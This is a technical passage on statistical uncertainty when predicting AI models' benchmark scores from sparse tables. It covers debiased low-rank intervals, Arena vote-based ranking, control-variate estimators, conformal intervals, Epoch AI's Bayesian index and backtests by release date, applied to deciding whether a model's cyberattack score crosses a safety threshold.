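On the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues studied, differences between model contributors explained about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than differences between architectures did. They caution that the contributor category mixes several things, including differences in training and documentation. Every factor structure they fitted left some correlations between questions unexplained.

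None of the methods above fully fixes this problem. Agarwal and colleagues also assume independent noise and leave more general noise to future work. Resampling whole families or developers instead of single scores, and using the spread of the resulting predictions as the standard error, is a partial remedy. It works poorly with only a few families, and it cannot detect a shift that all developers share.

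### Size

Chen and colleagues' theorem requires at least some constant times κ⁸μ³*r*³log³*n* scores per row. For a table with about 100 rows and columns and two factors, this expression is 8 × 98, or about 780, even in the best case, where the factors are equally strong and perfectly spread (κ = μ = 1). A table that is 23% filled has about 23 scores per row, and even a full one has only about 100.

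In real data, the factors are far from equal in strength. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's block of 11 models and seven benchmarks, the first factor explains 78% of the variation and the second 13%, so κ is about 2.5, which raises the requirement to about a million.

The interval may still work despite these numbers, because the theorem leaves the constant unspecified. In Chen and colleagues' hardest simulation, each row had 200 scores and the expression came to at least 41,000, yet coverage was still 92.3%. The constant may be tiny, or the condition may be much stricter than necessary. Either way, the theorem cannot establish that the interval is valid for a table of 100 rows, and simulations at that size are better evidence.

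If the errors were normally distributed, the excess error in Mai's simulations of the sparsest 100-by-100 tables with two factors would reduce the coverage of 95% intervals to about 76%. Coverage was probably higher for the typical table.

An analyst can replace the large-table formula with simulations of small tables. The simplest version, a plug-in bootstrap, treats the fitted table as the truth, adds fresh noise, refits, and records the errors. But if the fit is poor, the simulated tables will be unrealistic. *RECAP* (2026), a method for calibrating intervals by simulation, instead uses tables with a range of factor strengths and degrees of spread. On 32-by-32 tables with two factors and 40% of entries observed, its coverage was closer to the target than the bootstrap's, although some deviations remained. That test measured error over the whole table, so an analyst would have to adapt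 the method to a single missing score. The simulations also cover only the problems the analyst builds into them, so the intervals will not allow for a hidden skill unless some simulated models have one.

### Checks before quoting an interval

1. **Recompute the width for the particular cell.** Use the model's own scores, the benchmark's own scores and the target test's number of questions. Check that several of the model's scores are informative about the factors that matter for the target.
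2. **Simulate with the real pattern of gaps.** Generate tables with plausible factors and noise, hide the same cells, and count how often the interval covers the target. With 200 repetitions, the estimate of 95% coverage is good to about 3 points either way.
3. **Add a hidden skill to some of the simulations.** Find out how many extra points on the target test would take the true score over the threshold while the interval stayed below it. Then ask the developer whether any specialised training could have added that much.
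4. **Look for selective reporting.** Find scores that developers left out and outsiders later measured, and predict them from the earlier table. If the errors are mostly in one direction, the centre of the interval is probably wrong.
5. **Leave out one developer, model family or harness at a time.** If the prediction moves by much more than its standard error, the errors are probably correlated and the interval is too narrow.

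## Debiased and certified methods built for AI evaluation

In 2026 several research groups adapted these corrections to AI evaluation. Most of their methods need some of the model's real answers on the target test. The developer in the opening example has none for the sixth test, so the coverage figures below are more relevant to that developer when the model had answered few or no questions on the target.

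### Scores from human votes

Arena is a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, describe the results with a table that has one row per model and one column per type of task, such as mathematics or coding. (A tensor is a table with further dimensions, such as language.) Nobody observes a cell of this table directly. A vote depends only on the gap between two models' scores in one column:

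chance that A beats B on task *t* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*T*<sub>At</sub> − *T*<sub>Bt</sub>)</sup>)

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Adding the same number to every score in a column doesn't change the gaps, so the scores in each column are required to sum to zero.

If we assume the table is low-rank, we can use votes on coding to help estimate the scores for mathematics. One simulation had 200 models, 200 tasks, five factors and only about 300 votes per task. Fitting each task separately gave an average error of 2.69 on scores that ranged from −5 to 5, while the low-rank fit gave an average error of 0.28.

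Li and colleagues then correct the fit with a one-step estimator, which is similar to Xia and Yuan's split-sample method:

1. Divide the votes at random into several groups (six in the experiments).
2. Fit the low-rank table to all the groups but one.
3. In the remaining group, subtract the fitted chance from each vote, counted as 1 or 0. Add a weighted average of these residuals to the fitted score.
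4. Repeat with each group left out in turn, and average the results.

### Why uneven votes need a different correction

Weighting the residuals is difficult because the same error in a fitted gap can produce residuals of different sizes. Suppose the fit underestimates the gap between two models by 0.4. If they are nearly evenly matched, the stronger model will win about 10 percentage points more often than predicted. If it wins about 95% of the time, the same error changes its win rate by only 1.8 points, because the rate is already close to its ceiling. A simple correction that multiplies every residual by 4 recovers the full 0.4 in the even match but only 0.07 in the lopsided one.

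People also vote more on popular models and on subjects they care about. In the Arena data, the largest category had 7.1 times as many votes as the smallest.

One solution is to calculate the best weights for the whole table at once, accounting for how informative each vote is. This "efficient" version gives the narrowest intervals possible in large samples. But it requires solving a large system of equations, which can magnify errors in individual cells. In the worst case, the magnification grows with the square root of the table's longer side, *d*. The number of votes the theory requires then grows roughly with *d*² instead of *d*.

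The other solution, score whitening, divides each residual by *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the fitted chance. The divisor is 0.25 for an even match and 0.045 for a 95% favourite, so the correction is about 0.4 in both cases (0.10/0.25 and 0.018/0.045). An error in the gap then affects the correction equally for all votes, and the analyst no longer has to invert anything. If some pairings are rarer than others, the analyst also weights each vote by the inverse of its pairing's probability.

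Whitening widens the intervals because it magnifies the residuals from unexpected results most. When a 95% favourite loses, the residual goes from −0.95 to −21, while the residual for a loss in an even match goes from −0.5 to −2.

These are the coverage rates that Li and colleagues found for 95% intervals, over 500 repetitions:

| Data | Target | Efficient | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, even votes | One score | 94.2% | 94.0% |
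| Simulated, uneven votes | One score | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Simulated, 60,000 even votes | Chance that one model beats another | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Simulated, 80,000 even votes | Chance that one model beats another | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Arena | Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score | 93.0% | 98.6% |
| Arena | Chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 at mathematics | 95.4% | 98.6% |

The Arena data covered 30 models and 10 categories. Li and colleagues treated the scores from separate fits to all 81,150 votes as the truth, then estimated them from a fifth of the votes using three factors. For Gemini's mathematics score, the efficient version had a typical standard error of 0.163, compared with 0.274 when they fitted mathematics alone. Whitening gave 0.523, so on this table it was much less precise than using no low-rank model. The advantage of whitening is that its guarantee holds with fewer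 votes in large, uneven tables, but none of these experiments was hard enough to need that guarantee.

The Arena targets were measured, since a fifth of the votes is about 108 per model and category on average. The simulations are closer to the developer's problem, because the target cell had about three votes on average and would have had none in about 5% of repetitions. Coverage of 94% with so little direct evidence is encouraging, but the simulated table had exactly five factors, so it could not include a skill that the factors missed.

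### From scores to ranks

On a leaderboard of 30 models, each model's rank depends on its score gaps to the 29 others. If each gap has its own 95% interval and the errors are independent, all 29 intervals contain the true gaps only 23% of the time. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) notes that intervals designed to be valid individually can also fail when someone picks a model after seeing the ranking. Simultaneous intervals, which all contain their true values together with a stated probability, remain valid whichever model one picks, but they are wider.

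In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) build simultaneous intervals from the same kind of votes. They first compute a corrected estimate of every gap, using the efficient weights. To estimate how large the worst error is likely to be, they multiply each vote's contribution by a random number, add up the contributions for each gap, and record the largest total, measured in standard errors. They repeat this many times and use the 95th percentile in place of the usual 1.96. Each vote gets the same random number in every gap it affects, so the simulated errors in related gaps move together, as the real errors do.

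The gaps then give a range of possible ranks for each model. Suppose 4 of a model's 29 rivals are clearly better, 20 are clearly worse and 5 are too close to call. The model ranks between 5th and 10th, which certifies it as a top-10 model. If only 12 rivals were clearly worse, the range would be 5th to 18th, and whether the model is in the top 10 would be unresolved.

In simulations with 50 models, 50 tasks and 16,000 votes, the range contained the true rank every time, but it spanned about 37 of the 50 places on average. It correctly showed whether a model was in the top 10 in only 29% of cases, compared with 8% when each task was fitted separately.

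On Arena, Li and colleagues computed ranges for Gemini 2.5 Pro in all ten categories together:

| Votes used | Coverage per category | Average width, low-rank | Average width, separate fits | Top-10 status settled, low-rank | Top-10 status settled, separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.8% | 17.4 | 23.2 | 22% | 4% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 12.7 | 19.6 | 43% | 12% |
| 50% | 98.4% | 7.9 | 15.1 | 74% | 27% |
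| 100% | 95.8% | 6.7 | 9.1 | 87% | 61% |

Sharing information across categories clearly narrows the ranges. But coverage falls as the number of votes increases, which is what omitted factors would produce. More votes reduce the random error but not the error from representing ten categories with three factors. Similarly, in recovering the top ten, the low-rank fit made fewer mistakes than separate fits with 20% of the votes or less, but slightly more with 50%.

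The method is supposed to get all ten categories right together, but the 95.8% in the coverage column is the average for one category at a time. If no two misses fell in the same trial, all ten ranges could have been right in as few as 58% of trials.

As with the scores, the targets here already had data, in this case votes. The theory assumes that every task and every pair of models has a reasonable chance of being sampled, so it does not cover a test that a model has never taken. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) builds similar ranges of ranks when earlier results influence which comparisons people are asked to make, and adds predictions from AI judges, but it also starts from real votes. A rank also does not show whether a model meets a safety threshold, since the best of 30 models may be below the threshold, or the tenth best may be above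 it.

### Using predictions without having to trust them

A developer who can afford to run part of a test has a much safer option. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, estimate a model's average score on a benchmark after running it on a random sample of the questions. Their table has one row per model and one column per question. Older models have answered most of the questions, and a low-rank fit uses their results to predict the new model's score on every question. The estimate is

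average prediction on all questions + average of (real score − prediction) on the sampled questions

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the predictions for a new model average 70%. The developer runs 100 questions chosen at random. The model scores 60% on them, while the predictions for those 100 average 72%. The predictions were 12 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 70 − 12 = 58%. This is 2 points below the model's score on the sample, because the sample was predicted to be 2 points easier than the whole benchmark.

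The estimate is right on average even if the low-rank model is wrong. Write *S̄* for the model's true average over all the questions and *P̄* for the average prediction. A random sample has the same expected average as the whole set, so

expected correction = *S̄* − *P̄*

expected estimate = *P̄* + (*S̄* − *P̄*) = *S̄*

The predictions cancel out on average, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Statisticians call a quantity used this way a control variate.

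The argument requires that the sample is random and that the predictions don't depend on the answers used to check them. Fisch and colleagues approximately meet the second condition by dividing the questions into ten groups and predicting each group from a fit that excludes the new model's answers to that group. Whether the sample is random depends on the developer. If the predictions are accurate on easy questions and 20 points too high on hard ones, a sample of only easy questions would show no error, and the estimate would stay too high. If there are no answers from the new model, the second term can't be computed, and only the uncorrected prediction remains.

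The gain in precision depends on the correlation between predicted and real scores. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, a correlation of 0.6 removes about 36% of the variance and makes the interval about 20% narrower. A tuning step scales the predictions down if they are poor, so in large samples the interval is never wider than one from the real answers alone.

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on five collections of scores:

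| Benchmark | What it tests | Models or systems |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following instructions | 17 new, 204 older |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | 6 new, 102 older |
| Attributed question answering | Answers supported by evidence | 21, with one or two treated as new |
| WMT24++ | Translation into 55 languages | 15, with two treated as new |
| SWE-bench | Fixing software bugs | 12, with one or two treated as new |

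Over 10,000 resamples of the questions, the 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time, even when the new models had answered fewer than 20% of the questions. Without the correction, intervals based on the predictions did not have valid coverage, and the estimates were sometimes less accurate than those that ignored the predictions. At low sampling rates, the corrected intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than ordinary ones. With about 45% of the questions, the method could match the precision of an ordinary sample of 60%.

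The choice of older models affected the width of the intervals but not their coverage. Using only the weakest models narrowed the intervals the least. This matters for a frontier model, because all the older models in the table may be weaker than it is.

The correction also works when the factors miss a skill, as with the exploit training that put model C's cyberattack score at 95 instead of 80. If the cyberattack test consists of separate right-or-wrong questions, testing model C on a random 100 of them would give an estimate centred on 95, with a 95% interval of roughly ± 4 points.

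**Finding the best model.** *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) uses almost the same correction to find the highest-scoring model on a fixed set of questions. Running a model once on GAIA, a test of AI assistants, costs up to $2,829, so the paper's method, PULSE, concentrates on models that could still be the best. In experiments with about 2,200 models and six benchmarks, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model runs than a standard search method to find the best model 95% of the time.

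PULSE's intervals also have a guarantee for small samples, which CollabEval's lack, but they are wider. For 100 answers, a score near 50% and predictions with a correlation of 0.6, the formula that Tolochinsky and colleagues prove gives about ± 13.6 points, compared with ± 7.8 from the usual normal approximation. Even the wider interval requires a valid upper limit on the variance.

### Certificates for tests the model has not taken

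*Certifiable Evaluation* is the closest of these papers to the developer's problem. Karuturi and colleagues construct prediction intervals for a model's scores on tasks that it has not taken, using only its scores on other tasks. They assume the usual low-rank model, with noise that rarely takes extreme values. The width of the interval is at most proportional to

σ√*k* / σ<sub>min</sub>(*V*<sub>B</sub>)

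Here σ measures the noise in one score, *k* is the number of tested tasks and *V*<sub>B</sub> is the table of their weights. The smallest singular value of that table, σ<sub>min</sub>(*V*<sub>B</sub>), measures how well the tests determine the factor, or mix of factors, that they determine worst. The formula describes a worst case, in which the combined noise in *k* scores, about σ√*k*, falls on that factor or mix, where it causes the largest error.

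The last section had an example with two factors, in which coding tests have weights of +1 and +1, and mathematics tests have +1 and −1. These are the results for three ways of choosing five tests:

| Tests | Smallest singular value | √*k* / σ<sub>min</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Five coding | 0 | infinite |
| Four coding, one mathematics | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Two coding, three mathematics | 2 | 1.12 |

Five coding tests measure only the sum of the two levels. A cyberattack test that depends on their difference could then have any score.

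The same reasoning explains a lower limit that Karuturi and colleagues prove. If there are *r* factors and the model has taken fewer than *r* tests, no method can give a useful certificate for other tasks, because an unseen task may depend on a combination of levels that the tests don't measure. Their own table has an effective rank of eight. If all eight factors matter for the sixth test, the developer's five scores are too few, however accurate they are. A penalty that pulls the unmeasured levels towards the average would still produce a prediction, but the missing information would come from the penalty.

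The choice of tests therefore matters. Karuturi and colleagues add tests one at a time, each time choosing the one most informative about the factors. On a table of 157 language models and 86 tasks, this halved the width of the intervals compared with choosing tests at random. Coverage came within 0.8 percentage points of the 95% target.

That is the best coverage result for unseen tasks among these papers, but it depends on a strong assumption. The guarantee is an "oracle" certificate, meaning that the calculation treats as known something an analyst would have to estimate. Here that appears to be the tasks' weights, including those of the unseen task. In practice, analysts estimate the weights from other models' scores, and few models may have scores on a new or private test. Yuchi and colleagues' simulation showed how far coverage can fall when intervals treat estimated factors as exact.

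The guarantee also assumes that the table has exactly *r* factors plus noise. Model C's exploit training breaks that assumption, so its certificate would be centred on the wrong score. The 86 tasks came from only six collections, and Karuturi and colleagues report that tasks within a collection are highly redundant. Predicting one task from others in its collection is therefore easier than predicting a cyberattack test that resembles nothing else in the table. A single coverage figure for the whole table also does not show whether the misses were concentrated among the strongest models.

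Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* studies the broader question of when tests on some tasks can support a guarantee for a whole family of tasks. It finds that, for a model that must work in several environments, the number of tests required depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

### No direct test on a benchmark table

No one appears to have published a test of debiased intervals for single cells in a table of models by benchmarks, though one may exist. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attach intervals to BenchPress's predictions, but they set the widths from errors on held-out scores, not from a variance formula. Li and colleagues' Arena intervals are debiased, but they are for cells that people had already voted on.

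Nobody can observe the low-rank value, so a test on real scores has to use prediction intervals, which include the target benchmark's noise. If coverage is too low, the cause could be the formula, an omitted factor or a wrong noise estimate. Benchmarks with thousands of questions would make the result easier to interpret because their sampling noise is below 1 point, though differences between harnesses would remain.

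The data for such a test are public. An analyst could hide a tenth of the 2,604 scores in the 84-by-133 table, compute a debiased prediction interval for each, and count how many intervals contain the hidden score. With 260 cases, an estimate of 95% coverage would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the misses were independent, and more if they clustered in a few models. Repeating the test with only five scores left for each new model would better match the developer's situation.

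The analyst would have to choose σ before looking at the hidden scores. Adjusting σ until 95% of the intervals contained those scores would guarantee the right average coverage on them, even if the variance formula were poor. Only the coverage for the newest models, and for benchmarks with few close relatives, would then provide real evidence about the formula.

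## Setting interval widths from held-out errors

The formula intervals are based on a theory of how errors arise, so they are too narrow if the theory omits a source of error. Conformal intervals get their width from the predictor's errors on known scores. The analyst hides some of these scores, predicts them, and makes the intervals wide enough to contain a chosen share of the hidden scores, such as 90%. These are prediction intervals because the hidden scores are real test results, which include test noise.

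The method has five steps:

1. Hide some known scores and fit the table to the rest.
2. Predict the hidden scores and record the size of each error.
3. Estimate a risk for each prediction, meaning how large an error to expect, using only information available before the test. Divide each error by its risk.
4. Take the 90th percentile of these ratios.
5. For a new prediction, multiply its estimated risk by that percentile. The interval extends this far on either side.

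### An example with ten errors

Suppose an analyst has hidden ten scores, with these results:

| Predicted | Actual | Error | Risk | Error ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 61 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 82 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 43 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 71 | 74 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 38 | 34 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 93 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 54 | 48 | 6 | 5 | 1.20 |
| 66 | 69 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 62 | 12 | 6 | 2.00 |
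| 33 | 43 | 10 | 4 | 2.50 |

For a 90% interval, the analyst adds one to the number of ratios, multiplies by 0.9, rounds up, and takes the ratio in that position, counting from the smallest. Here 11 × 0.9 is 9.9, so the analyst uses the tenth ratio, 2.5. A new ratio could rank anywhere from first to eleventh among the eleven. If all eleven ranks are equally likely, it will be below 2.5 ten times in eleven, or 91% of the time. It will be below 2.0 only nine times in eleven, or 82%, even though nine of the ten held-out ratios are no larger than 2.0. With fewer than nine held-out scores, no finite interval has a 90% guarantee.

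Suppose the sixth benchmark has a safety threshold of 60, and the new model's predicted score is 47 with a risk of 6. The interval is 47 ± 15, or 32 to 62, which includes the threshold, so the developer should run the test. A multiplier of 2.0 would have given an interval of 35 to 59, with only 82% coverage, and the developer would have skipped the test.

Without the division by risk, every prediction would get the same ± 12, the largest error in the table. Dividing by risk gives ± 10 to a prediction with a risk of 4 and ± 15 to one with a risk of 6. Only the relative sizes of the risks matter, because doubling all of them would halve the ratios and leave the intervals unchanged. Bad risk estimates make some intervals too wide and others too narrow, but they don't reduce average coverage.

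### The guarantee and its condition

The 90% guarantee holds if the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means that all orderings of the eleven cases are equally likely. The analyst must also fit the table and the risk estimate without using the held-out scores. The guarantee does not require low rank, normal noise or even a good predictor.

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out scores as well as over new cases. A set of ten might by chance contain only small errors, which would make the intervals too narrow. If the ratios are independent, intervals set by the largest of ten have an 11% chance of covering less than 80% of new cases. With 1,000 ratios, coverage would usually be within 2 percentage points of 90%.

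A developer worried only about underestimates can keep the sign of each error by subtracting the prediction from the actual score, then dividing by the risk. The 90th percentile of these signed ratios gives an upper bound that at most 10% of new scores should exceed. Unlike an ordinary 90% interval, this bound makes no allowance for overestimates.

### How BenchPress estimates risk

Zeng and Papailiopoulos first tested which features of a model or benchmark affect the size of BenchPress's errors. A benchmark was easier to predict if its scores were less spread out, if more models had taken it, and if another benchmark correlated strongly with it. A model was easier to predict if it had more known scores and a close peer in the table. Neither hiding every benchmark in the same category nor hiding every model from the same developer made a significant difference.

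The risk estimate uses 16 features. Eight describe the data available for a cell, such as the number of scores in its row and column and the strength of the closest correlations. The other eight measure disagreement among 15 predictors, including BenchPress at three penalty strengths. A small neural network trained on held-out scores uses these features to predict the size of BenchPress's error.

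Predictions with lower estimated risk were more accurate. The median error was 1.83 points for the lowest-risk fifth of predictions, 2.51 for the lowest-risk two fifths, 3.10 for the lowest-risk three fifths and 4.63 for all predictions. Some of the low-risk predictions are probably for benchmarks on which most models score about the same, where small errors are easy to achieve.

Agreement among the predictors is weaker evidence than it seems, because 12 of the 15 are two-factor fits. If the two factors don't capture a skill, such as one from model C's exploit training, those 12 can all miss it, and the estimated risk could still be low.

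The reported accuracy may also be slightly overstated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos intended to learn each score's risk from errors on other scores. They trained the risk estimate for each of 30 test splits on the other 29, but the same scores recur across splits, which contain about 20,000 predictions of only 2,604 scores. Unless they removed the repeats, they trained the network on errors for many of the scores they tested it on.

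### How wide the intervals are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report these interval widths, in score points:

| Features used for the risk | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among predictors | 19.4 | 27.4 | 36.4 |
| Data available | 20.4 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Both | 19.6 | 27.0 | 35.4 |

Combining the two kinds of feature barely narrows the intervals. A 90% interval 27.0 points wide extends 13.5 points on either side of the prediction, so it lies entirely below a threshold of 60 only if the predicted score is under 46.5. For a 95% interval, the predicted score must be under 42.3.

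In a separate experiment, they took the 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores, hid ten scores on each, and varied how many of the benchmark's other scores the predictor could use:

| Other scores available on the benchmark | Median error | Coverage of 80% intervals | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.83 | 79.9% | 32.3 |
| 10 | 4.96 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.93 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.69 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

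Most of the improvement came from the first ten scores. With only five scores, even the 80% interval was about ±16 points. A developer's private test of dangerous skills might easily have results for only five earlier models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos set each benchmark's interval width from errors on the other 22, then averaged coverage over all 23. The 80th percentile of the errors on 22 benchmarks is close to the 80th percentile on all 23, so average coverage had to come out near 80%. That average is therefore weak evidence that the intervals are reliable on each benchmark, because coverage could still have been 95% on some and 50% on others.

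### Why they are wider than the formula intervals

The illustrative formula gave a 95% confidence interval of ± 4.0 points for the low-rank value and a 95% prediction interval of ± 10.6. Only the prediction interval is comparable with BenchPress's. BenchPress's errors also come from fits with half of each model's scores hidden. Halving the data in the formula gives a fairer comparison:

| Level | BenchPress half-width | Formula half-width, noise of 5 points | Noise needed to match |
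|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.8 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 13.5 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| 95% | 17.7 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

The noise level needed rises from row to row, so no single value makes the formula match at all three levels. With normal errors, a 95% interval is 1.53 times as wide as an 80% interval, but BenchPress's is 1.81 times as wide. Its errors therefore have heavier tails than a normal distribution, even after they are divided by risk.

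Several things could explain the gap:

- **The assumed noise is too low.** On a benchmark with only 30 questions, the standard deviation would be about 9 points at a score near 50%.
- **The data are uneven.** Models and benchmarks with few scores need wider intervals. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the formula gave only ± 12.6 at the 95% level for a model with five scores on a benchmark with eight.
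- **The test conditions are mixed.** If differences between harnesses added an independent error of 5 points to every score, the total noise would be 7.1 points. That would account for nearly all of the gap at 90%.
- **The fit omits factors.** Real skills outside the two factors would widen the intervals just as much as harness differences of the same size.

A developer can't distinguish between these causes using the widths alone. The distinction matters because running all the tests in one harness would remove the error from mixed conditions but not the error from omitted factors.

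Gui and colleagues combine the two approaches by using the formula's standard error as the risk. The formula then sets the relative widths of the intervals, and the held-out errors set their overall scale. The noise level multiplies every standard error equally, so it cancels out and the analyst doesn't need to know it.

They compared these intervals with ones from the formula alone on simulated 500-by-500 tables with eight factors. The conformal intervals had close to 90% coverage whether the fitted model had two factors or 40. The formula's coverage was often well below 90% when the model had too many factors, because the extra factors fitted noise and made the estimated noise level too low. On daily sales from 1,115 drug stores, with values missing unevenly, the formula's coverage fell to 75% for models with the most factors, while the conformal intervals' coverage stayed near 90%.

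### Scores that nobody reported

Somebody chose to report every held-out score, so these scores cannot be used to measure errors on results that developers withheld. They also come from models and benchmarks already in the table, so they provide no evidence about a private test with no reported results and may be a poor guide to newer models.

Coverage is also an average, so intervals with the right overall coverage can still miss often on one kind of test or model. An analyst could calibrate separately on cyberattack tests or on the strongest models, but each group would need at least nine held-out scores for a 90% interval, and many more for its width to be stable.

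**Weighting the errors.** If some cells are more likely to have scores than others, Gui and colleagues weight each held-out error by the odds that its cell would be missing:

weight = (1 − *p*<sub>ij</sub>) / *p*<sub>ij</sub>

where *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that model *i* has a reported score on benchmark *j*. A cell with a 20% chance of being reported is four times as likely to be missing as present, so its error gets a weight of 4. A cell with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1.

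Suppose an analyst has 80 held-out scores from cells with a 50% chance of being measured and 20 from cells with a 20% chance. Intervals of a certain width miss four of the 80 and six of the 20, so they cover 90% of the held-out scores. Giving each of the 20 scores a weight of 4 makes the weighted misses 4 + 6 × 4 = 28 out of 80 + 20 × 4 = 160, so the intervals would cover only about 82% of the missing scores. The weighted method widens the intervals until the weighted misses fall to 10%.

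Cells that are very unlikely to be reported can make intervals infinite. To guarantee coverage, the method adds one imaginary, infinitely large error with the weight of the cell to be predicted. The quickest version saves computation by using the largest weight of any missing cell for all of them. In the 84-by-133 table, with a tenth of the scores held out, the weights of the held-out errors would add up to about 857. A single missing cell with a 1% chance of being reported has a weight of 99, which is more than 10% of the new total of 956, so every 90% interval would be infinite. A slower version calculates the weights separately for each cell, which keeps the other cells' intervals finite.

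**Estimating the chances.** Nobody knows the true reporting probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate them from the pattern of gaps. Gui and colleagues prove that average coverage falls by no more than the average error in the normalised weights. In their simplest model, the log-odds of a score being reported are the sum of a number for the row and a number for the column. The possible loss of coverage is then at most some constant times

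√(log(longer side) / shorter side)

For an 84-by-133 table, this expression is 0.24. If the constant were 1, a nominal 90% interval would be guaranteed only 66% coverage, though the actual loss of coverage may be much smaller. In the paper's simulations, estimated probabilities worked nearly as well as the true ones, except for mild undercoverage when the noisiest cells were also the least likely to be observed. This could happen with specialised benchmarks that have few questions and few reported scores.

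**Gaps that depend on hidden traits.** The simple model assumes that popular models and popular benchmarks have more scores, but it does not let reporting depend on how well a particular model does on a particular benchmark. *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (Lunde, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows the chance of a gap to depend on hidden traits of the row and column that also affect the value. They note that a guarantee for missing entries in a table of fixed size is impossible if the analyst does not know how the gaps arose, but they prove that coverage approaches its target as the table grows if not too many entries are missing.

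Their method can also guarantee coverage among the missing entries whose predicted values are above a chosen level. This is more relevant to safety decisions, since the models with the highest predicted cyberattack scores matter most.

Applying the method to benchmarks would take more work. The theory covers networks, in which the rows and columns list the same things, such as countries that trade with one another. A benchmark table that is 77% empty may also have too many gaps for the method. The theory also treats all rows as interchangeable before anyone sees the data, which is doubtful if one row is a new frontier model and another is a two-year-old model.

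According to Lunde and colleagues, the conformal method of Liang and colleagues guarantees coverage for groups of entries at once but requires knowing the exact reporting probabilities. Shao and Zhang's conformal method allows any pattern of gaps, even one that an adversary chose, but the analyst must pick the entry to predict without looking at the data.

### Epoch AI's Bayesian index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a probability model instead of held-out errors to quantify uncertainty. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

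1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The method estimates them together, starting from wide priors for capability and difficulty. This gives a probability distribution for each model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as an average and a 90% credible interval. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so every other interval is relative to those two models.

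An interval for capability is much narrower than an interval for a score. The reasoning test ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 has an expected score of 72%. If its credible interval were 148 to 152, the expected score would range from 63% to 80%. The actual score also includes benchmark noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10 points at a score of 50%, it would have one of 9 points at 72%, and the 90% prediction interval would be about ±17 points.

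Epoch AI estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and reduces it for expected scores near 0% or 100%. Because its statistical model gives each AI model only one ability score, the noise level also includes differences in any other skills that a benchmark measures. A cyberattack test that general ability predicts poorly would therefore get wider intervals, but for every AI model instead of only the one with unusual training.

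The results also depend on how Epoch AI handles scores of exactly 0% and 100%. The probability distribution for scores cannot produce these values, so Epoch AI moves them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) criticises the index on this point in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Under the distribution's formula, with benchmark noise of 10 points at a score of 50%, recording a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% makes it about 80 times stronger as evidence that the model's expected score is 98% rather than 90%.

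Epoch AI requires checks on the computation for every fit, such as whether separate runs of the sampling procedure agree. These checks do not test whether 90% intervals contain 90% of held-out scores. An analyst could test this by hiding known scores and counting how many fall inside their prediction intervals. If too few do, the analyst could use the Bayesian standard deviation as the risk in the conformal method and set the interval widths from the held-out errors.

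## Testing predictions on newer and stronger models

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from tests that hide random scores and leave later models in the table. An analyst who hides some of GPT-5's scores can still predict them from its other scores and from those of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and the competitors that caught up in the following months. A developer with a new model has no later models to use, and perhaps only five scores for the new model itself. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply either, because a model stronger than all its predecessors is not exchangeable with them.

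### How to run a test by release date

A fairer test puts the analyst in the developer's position at some point in the past:

1. Pick a past model. Delete every other model that came out on the same day or later, including smaller versions of the chosen one.
2. Delete any score that nobody had published by that day, even if it belongs to an older model.
3. Choose the rank, penalty and interval widths using only what is left.
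4. Reveal the few scores a developer would have had, such as the same five probe benchmarks each time.
5. Predict the model's other scores and measure the errors on those alone. Keep the sign of each error, because underestimates are the dangerous ones.
6. Move on to the next model, and report the errors for each model separately.

The analyst can set the interval widths in step 3 using the errors from earlier rounds of the same test, since those errors also come from predicting new models' scores with data from old ones.

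### BenchPress on 27 new releases

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a version of this test on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025, each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, they fitted BenchPress to the 23 to 59 models released before it. They then revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores at random, predicted the others, and repeated this ten times. The median error for a typical model was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

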